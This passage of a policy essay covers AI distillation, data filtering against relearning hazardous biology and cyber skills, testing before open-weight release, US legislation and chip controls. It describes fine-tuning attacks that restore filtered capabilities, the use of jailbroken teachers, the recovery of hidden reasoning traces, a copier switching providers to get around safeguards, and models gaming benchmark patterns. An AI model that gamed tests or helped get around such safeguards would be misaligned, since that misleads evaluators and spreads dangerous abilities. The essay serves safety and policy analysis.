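where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its size. At $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and at $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the student starts from scratch. More damage gave more resistance and took more computing to repair. The strongest setting matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data, whereas a filter has to judge all of it.

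The evidence is more limited for dangerous subjects. For these, the team used Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and damaged it only mildly, shrinking every parameter by a quarter. The repaired model relearned hazardous biology and cyber knowledge more slowly than one that had only undergone unlearning, but it also scored 4.88% lower on a general knowledge test, perhaps because the repair was so short.

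Many developers already distil their large models into small ones, so adding an unlearning step first would cost little more. But this protects only the students the developer trains itself. Someone else who trains a student on the original model's outputs can still use whatever that model answers.

### Would a filtered model stay ignorant with a strong teacher?

All of these attacks used ordinary text on the missing subject, such as papers, Korean web pages or sums. It is unclear whether a filtered student would also resist training on a strong teacher's answers. Kaunismaa and colleagues' chemistry experiment doesn't settle this, because its students were ordinary open-weight models. Casper and colleagues list distillation among the kinds of tampering that researchers had not yet seriously tried against tamper-resistant models, and published tests of a filtered student with a strong teacher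 are hard to find.

There is reason to expect that training on a teacher's outputs would work better than training on the papers did. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two chips, so computing power was not a barrier. O'Brien and colleagues hope that the need for good training data will be an obstacle, and note that the papers and test questions they borrowed cost over $200,000 to put together. But a strong teacher can write a useful set for about $200. The main chemistry set was about one-thirtieth the size of the set of biology papers, yet it improved Llama when textbooks had not. A model that resists 10,000 steps of training on papers may therefore resist fewer steps of training on a teacher's outputs.

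O'Brien and colleagues came close to testing this in an experiment that failed. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers with false information, hoping that training a model on falsehoods would make the truth harder for it to learn. Instead, fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that the models learned to exploit patterns in the test questions. This is plausible, and would mean that the scores rose without any gain in real knowledge.

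The chemistry results suggest that how hard it is to teach an open model harmful skills depends on what the model is missing. Kaunismaa and colleagues found gains mostly in general chemistry, which a filter aimed at weapons leaves in the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a filter that removes single tokens instead of whole documents. It explains that an ideal filter would remove whatever directly improves a dangerous capability, while its own classifier removes tokens on related subjects. Training on a stronger model's harmless answers should therefore still make a student with filtered training data better at ordinary laboratory work.

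Filtering is probably more effective against specific dangerous facts. Some of Llama's gain came from drawing out knowledge already in its weights, and a filtered model has less to draw out. A teacher that refuses dangerous questions won't supply the missing facts either. A filtered student would most likely still improve, but less than Llama did, and least on tasks that depend on the facts the filter removed. Much of this protection is lost if the teacher has been jailbroken or the attacker can put the facts in the prompt. Filtering the student therefore makes the teacher's refusals more valuable, because the withheld facts are no longer in the student's weights.

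Protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids rather than text, show a similar pattern. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) left viral sequences out of pre-training and measured how well each model's ranking of proteins agreed with laboratory results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On viral proteins, the filtered model scored 0.116 below the unfiltered one. Fine-tuning both models on data that included viral proteins reduced the gap to 0.063, and further training on the withheld sequences left no measurable gap. Filtering made the ability harder to recover, but anyone with the missing data could restore it.

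Researchers could run the missing experiment now, because O'Brien and colleagues released their models. They could fine-tune the filtered and unfiltered versions on the same harmless biology answers from a frontier model, then give both the same proxy test to see whether the filter still makes a difference. These small models might learn little from any teacher, so a second trial with a larger model would be worth the money.

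### Testing before release

A developer can test any defence by attacking the model before releasing it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. When Casper and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test.

Tse and colleagues call worst-case fine-tuning tests, including tests for distillation, a necessary step before open release. They ask developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, and so to set a lower danger threshold than for a closed model. Under their framework, a model with broadly acceptable risk can be released in full, one with tolerable risk is released first to vetted users or kept on the developer's servers, and one that crosses a red line is not released.

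This is a good standard, and notably Z.ai helped write it, but it is voluntary. Under the framework, developers should also repeat their tests when they change a model's training data, design, tools or form of release. These are all changes the developer makes, so a new test wouldn't be triggered if another company released a better teacher.

### Attackers choose the student

These measures apply only to the developers who adopt them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no common standard for deciding when to release weights, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. An attacker needs only one capable model to train, so if five developers filter their data and an equally capable sixth does not, the attacker will use the sixth developer's model.

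Filtering also can't change models that have already been released. It still has some value if it starts late, because attackers would have to use an older student, and older models will fall behind newer ones. But the chemistry experiment showed that an older student can still gain from training on a newer teacher's outputs.

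## What can governments do?

A developer can close a copier's accounts but can do little to punish a company in another country. Governments can prosecute people who use false identities, cut companies off from American technology, and restrict the sale of chips. As of early December 2026, the US government had threatened Chinese companies with penalties for unauthorised distillation but doesn't appear to have imposed any for that reason.

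Governments can also use the months before open-weight models catch up to protect people against the abilities about to spread. This helps whether other developers copy an ability or develop it independently.

### What the law already forbids

Closed developers' terms of use generally forbid customers from using model outputs to build competing models. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models, writes that this rule has gone largely unenforced. Before the recent Chinese cases, he counts only one prominent case in which a developer restricted a company's accounts. A contract also binds only those who agreed to it, so a company that buys saved conversations from a reseller, as SenseTime allegedly did, may never have agreed to any limits on their use.

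*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains why intellectual property law doesn't fit distillation well either. Copyright can protect a model's software code, but a distiller never sees the code. American law doesn't recognise an AI system as an author, so copyright covers a model's answer only if a human contributed enough to it. That human would more often be the customer than the developer. Training on a model's answers doesn't by itself use a patented method, and the frontier developers haven't claimed that it does.

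Trade secret law protects information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's weights can qualify, but its ordinary answers go to anyone with an account. In January 2026, a federal judge dismissed a user's trade secret claim against OpenAI, according to Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI*. The user claimed that OpenAI took ideas she had developed in a public AI tool, but the judge found that she had voluntarily shared them with a company that had no duty to keep them confidential. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it involved a user suing a developer rather than the reverse. Still, a developer that sells its model's answers to the public could face a similar objection if it claimed those answers were trade secrets.

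The best precedent for developers is probably Compulife Software v. Newman, in which a federal appeals court allowed a trade secret claim over mass scraping of life insurance quotes to proceed. Anyone could get a quote online, but the defendant had allegedly collected enough of a private database to threaten its owner's business. Sokhansanj doubts that the case helps AI developers, because it involved a database and alleged copying of code. Claude's answers aren't entries in a database, and a copier who collects them doesn't get Claude's weights.

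Sokhansanj thinks the case would be different if copiers obtained full hidden reasoning or token probabilities, but in July he saw no evidence of that. Since then, researchers have recovered full traces from two commercial models, and Anthropic said in October that its new defences had sharply cut the reasoning that copiers extract. A trade secret claim over hidden reasoning therefore looks somewhat stronger now, though the developer might have to show that the copier got the real trace and not a reconstruction.

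The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, is more promising. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to see information don't break this law merely by using the information for a forbidden purpose. Training on answers from an account opened honestly therefore probably isn't hacking. But in United States v. Cuomo, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had used other people's credentials to extract protected records from a public state website. A company that returns under false names after being banned looks more like those defendants.

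No court appears to have ruled on a distillation case. Blumberg's *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on* reports that a judge has twice dismissed xAI's trade secret claims against OpenAI over poached employees. In February, the judge found that xAI had failed to show any misconduct by OpenAI itself. A developer suing over distillation would have its own account records as evidence, but it would still have to make a company in China answer the suit and pay.

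### The bill on model theft

The main proposal in the U.S. Congress is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, or H.R. 8283, which two Republicans, Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, introduced on 15 April. In its original text, a "model extraction attack" is the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also do at least one of the following:

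- get around access controls, identity checks or geographic limits;
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- break terms of use that specifically prohibit training another model on the outputs.

Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and coordination of the requests, or from how well their timing matches another model's development.

The third condition covers much more than the hacking law does. A foreign start-up that used its own name and paid its bills could still commit an "attack" by training on the model's answers. It wouldn't have to be Chinese, because the definition of an "entity of concern" includes any foreign person or company that carries out such an attack. American companies are exempt, so the bill wouldn't apply to xAI, whose owner has admitted using OpenAI's outputs.

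If the bill became law, the government would have 180 days to work out which foreign organisations had carried out attacks or sold access through fraudulent accounts. The State Department would publish a list of attackers. By day 210, a committee led by the Commerce Department would vote on whether to add offenders to the Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers can sell to listed organisations. The president could also choose to freeze offenders' property in the United States.

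The dates leave an odd gap. The vote covers only attacks after the assessment is complete, so if the assessment took the full 180 days, the committee would have 30 days of new conduct to consider. The campaigns of summer 2026 could still lead to frozen property, but not to this vote. (The Commerce Department can already add companies to the Entity List without the bill.)

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends making the sanctions optional, because the president can then offer not to impose them if a company stops copying. It also argues that the public assessment is valuable, since the debate has relied heavily on the accusers' own disclosures. An official finding of how much distillation contributed to particular Chinese models would be useful even if no sanctions followed.

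The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April. CBO's *H.R. 8283, as ordered reported by the House Committee on Foreign Affairs* (2026), a cost estimate from Congress's budget office, predicts that the bill would affect only a small number of people or organisations. Neither chamber appears to have passed it. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, it will expire and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. Only two of the bill's 21 cosponsors are Democrats, according to The Lobby News' *H.R. 8283*, but the committee's Democrats also supported it.

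### Standards, warnings and threats

The milder AI Cyber Defense Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced it on 22 October, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. NIST would have to start within 180 days and publish the standards within a year of establishing them, but the bill sets no deadline for establishing them. The bill went to the House science committee.

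The White House has taken modest steps without Congress. In his 23 April memo accusing China-based groups of copying, Michael Kratsios also committed the administration to sharing information with developers, helping them coordinate, developing best practices and exploring ways to hold foreign copiers accountable. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that this would frighten China's AI companies.

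Helping developers coordinate could do more than the memo's cautious wording suggests. Z.ai allegedly switched from Claude Fable to another American model when Fable's safeguards hindered it, and a warning from Anthropic might have helped the second developer notice any copying. But competitors who exchange information risk breaking antitrust law. According to Just Security, uncertainty about what the law allows has limited what developers share through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Law Reform Institute has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that narrow sharing about copying is lawful, as they did for cybersecurity information in 2014. Such confirmation would cost the government little, and even Sokhansanj, who opposes treating distillation as theft, supports it.

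In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert copying on an industrial scale. TechCentral's *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms* notes that a listing could severely restrict Moonshot's access to American chips, software and cloud services. Bessent also said the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones, according to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026). That could be strong evidence, but the government doesn't seem to have published its tests.

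China's commerce ministry threatened retaliation after Bessent's statement. In September it did so again, promising "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper.

The US and Chinese governments have also talked. In April the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message and told its diplomats to warn other countries. AI was due to come up again when Trump hosted Xi Jinping in September, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. There appears to be no public agreement on distillation. An agreement on false accounts seems more achievable than one on distillation in general, since Chinese regulators defended distillation in July but were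 open to acting against theft.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that no Chinese developer was on the Entity List because of distillation by mid-October. None appears to have been added for that reason since. In November the government acted on chips instead. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. A week later it put seven Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a big Nvidia customer that others had accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

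| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| H.R. 8283 on model theft | Through committee, apparently not passed by either chamber |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | In committee |
| White House memo on distillation | Issued in April |
| Sanctions or Entity List designations for distillation | Threatened, apparently none imposed |
| Rule on renting restricted chips abroad | Issued in November as an interim rule |
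| Three bills on chip exports | Cleared for the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed |

### Does copying undermine chip controls?

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China partly to slow the training of frontier models there. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports H.R. 8283, calls distillation a loophole in these controls because Chinese companies can copy American models instead of training their own. The argument has some merit. Claude's outputs are computed on chips in its developer's or a cloud provider's data centre, so a Chinese company that trains on them benefits from computing it may be unable to do at home.

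Anthropic argues instead that distillation at scale also needs advanced chips, so the controls limit both it and direct training. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, quotes the company's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, who put the US lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation. He did not explain how he arrived at the second estimate.

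Both arguments are partly right, because they apply to different amounts of copying. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned their 32-billion-parameter student in about seven chip-hours, and no export rule will prevent that. But a company that wants to match a frontier model and serve millions of customers still needs many chips, no matter how many answers it has bought. Kratsios accused Moonshot both of copying Claude and of using servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips in Thailand, probably for training. If he is right, Moonshot thought it needed both the answers and the chips. Chip controls can therefore slow the companies behind the largest copying campaigns, but they don't prevent someone from training a small student in a narrow dangerous skill.

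Critics say the controls help China build its own chip industry. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares them with a 1998 law he voted for, which treated commercial satellites as munitions. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The increase doesn't show how fast Huawei would have grown without the controls.

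American policy has also been inconsistent. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Lau and colleagues. Four months later, three other agencies accused Alibaba of industrial-scale copying. (None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped its shipments of the H200, its most advanced licensed chip.)

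Congress may soon settle some of this. Eastland reported in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. One would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limit remote access to advanced chips abroad. The others would restrict chipmaking equipment and require ways to track exported chips. Her report doesn't mention H.R. 8283.

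### The case against restricting distillation

It is hard to write a rule that covers the Chinese campaigns but not ordinary research. Lambert describes a developer who uses a GPT model to write training examples for a small model that converts scanned documents to text. The developer then runs the small model on a huge number of documents and trains a new model on the resulting text. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the new model is distilled from GPT, and under H.R. 8283 the answer might determine whether a foreign developer ends up on a public list of attackers.

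A lot of useful work falls in this grey area. Lambert says his own team's Olmo models were trained on outputs from a mix of open and closed models, and Nvidia's Nemotron models largely on outputs from Chinese open-weight ones. He doesn't expect Congress to ban open models outright. But if using a Chinese model brought legal risk because its developer had copied Claude, universities and small companies would probably stop using it, and he thinks it would take more than six months for replacements to become widely used. Just Security, which favours sanctions, acknowledges that blocking a Chinese developer's property would raise hard questions for American companies that have built products on its models.

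Fedasiuk argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, since any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He would instead sanction companies for industrial-scale fraud, which he expects to slow Chinese developers rather than stop them. Fraud is a better target than distillation because false identities are easier to define and harder to excuse. But targeting fraud does little about copying like that in the chemistry experiment, because someone who uses a genuine account to ask 5,000 harmless questions and trains a model on the answers has broken the terms of use but hasn't faked anything.

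Critics also accuse American developers of hypocrisy over training data, as Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* does. American developers learn from Chinese models too. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. Moonshot gives K2.5's weights away, so this is very different from opening thousands of false accounts.

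The charge of hypocrisy is a good reason not to give AI developers a new property right in their models' answers. Sokhansanj warns that such a right would let frontier developers learn from everybody else while stopping others from learning from them. The charge is less relevant to dangerous abilities, because a copied model that helped someone attack a hospital would do the same harm whether or not the original model had been trained on pirated books.

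Sokhansanj wants CAISI to find out how much distillation adds to dangerous abilities before Congress goes further. He notes that DeepSeek built one of China's most powerful models even though Anthropic's February count for it was only 150,000 exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's September count for DeepSeek was far higher, which weakens his argument, but his proposal is still good.

### Using the lag to prepare

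If an open-weight model will match a closed one within months, governments can use those months to prepare. Özcan and colleagues propose both cautious release and investment in public institutions' ability to monitor misuse and respond to it. Whitesides defends his bill similarly, saying that every month without copying is "a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs". If Chhabra's guess is right, ending copying would double the time governments have.

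A developer can initially limit a new model's most dangerous abilities to users it has checked, as Anthropic did with Mythos. This limits early misuse. It also delays copying, because people without access can't collect the model's answers to train another model. The disadvantage is that honest researchers have to wait while a few companies decide whom to trust.

Defenders should be among the first users, so they can find flaws in their software before attackers do. The AI Cyber Defense Act would bring together AI companies and operators of infrastructure such as power grids to write standards for this work, and in July the White House began an initiative to coordinate with AI companies on software vulnerabilities, according to Seth.

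Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox fixes into working exploits in a test, which shows how dangerous the delay before installation has become. A browser can update itself within days, but a hospital may have to test each update on equipment that it can't switch off. Governments could pay for testing and installing updates, or set deadlines for it.

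Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Someone with good instructions from a model may still need materials, so screening can stop them even if no one knows which model they used. A buyer refused by one supplier can turn to a less careful one, which is a reason to require screening by law. Screening DNA orders does not address chemical weapons.

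Critics doubt that defenders can move fast enough, as Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argued about hospitals and ransomware gangs. A lag of three to seven months gives any large institution little time to prepare. Preparation is especially slow in biology, since developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than fixing a program. Özcan and colleagues point out that nobody systematically tracks when models cross dangerous thresholds, so governments may learn that one has done so only after people have downloaded it. Preparation therefore depends on testing the best closed models early enough to act on the results.

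Others object to the restrictions on access. Fedasiuk cites the investor Bill Gurley, who argues that treating open models as a danger to be licensed violates free-market principles. That objection doesn't apply to patching or DNA screening, which would be worth having even if distillation turned out to matter very little.

### Whom each measure reaches

| Measure | State-backed laboratory | Company | Lone misuser |
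|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits and prosecutions | Weak if its government protects it | Useful if it has staff or property abroad | Useful if police can identify the person |
| Entity List and sanctions | Weak if it already manages without American suppliers | Strong if it needs American chips, cloud services or customers | Almost none |
| Chip controls | Slow large training runs | Slow large training runs | None |
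| Closing accounts and sharing warnings | Raises its costs | Raises its costs | Small question sets are easy to miss |
| Narrow first access | Delays copying, unless it steals the weights | Delays copying | Delays misuse until an open model catches up |
| DNA screening | Weak, since a state can equip its own laboratories | Seldom relevant | Can block some biological plans |
| Faster patching | Removes known flaws, but not those it keeps secret | Removes known flaws | Removes most of the flaws the person could use |

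These are judgements rather than measurements, and the three groups overlap. A company can receive state support, for example.

Sanctions and chip controls can affect a lone misuser indirectly. Few people who want to misuse a model will train one themselves, because they can download one that a company has trained. If sanctions or a chip shortage delay the next Kimi or Qwen, everyone gets it later, including misusers. But sanctions can't remove copies of the current Kimi that people have already downloaded.
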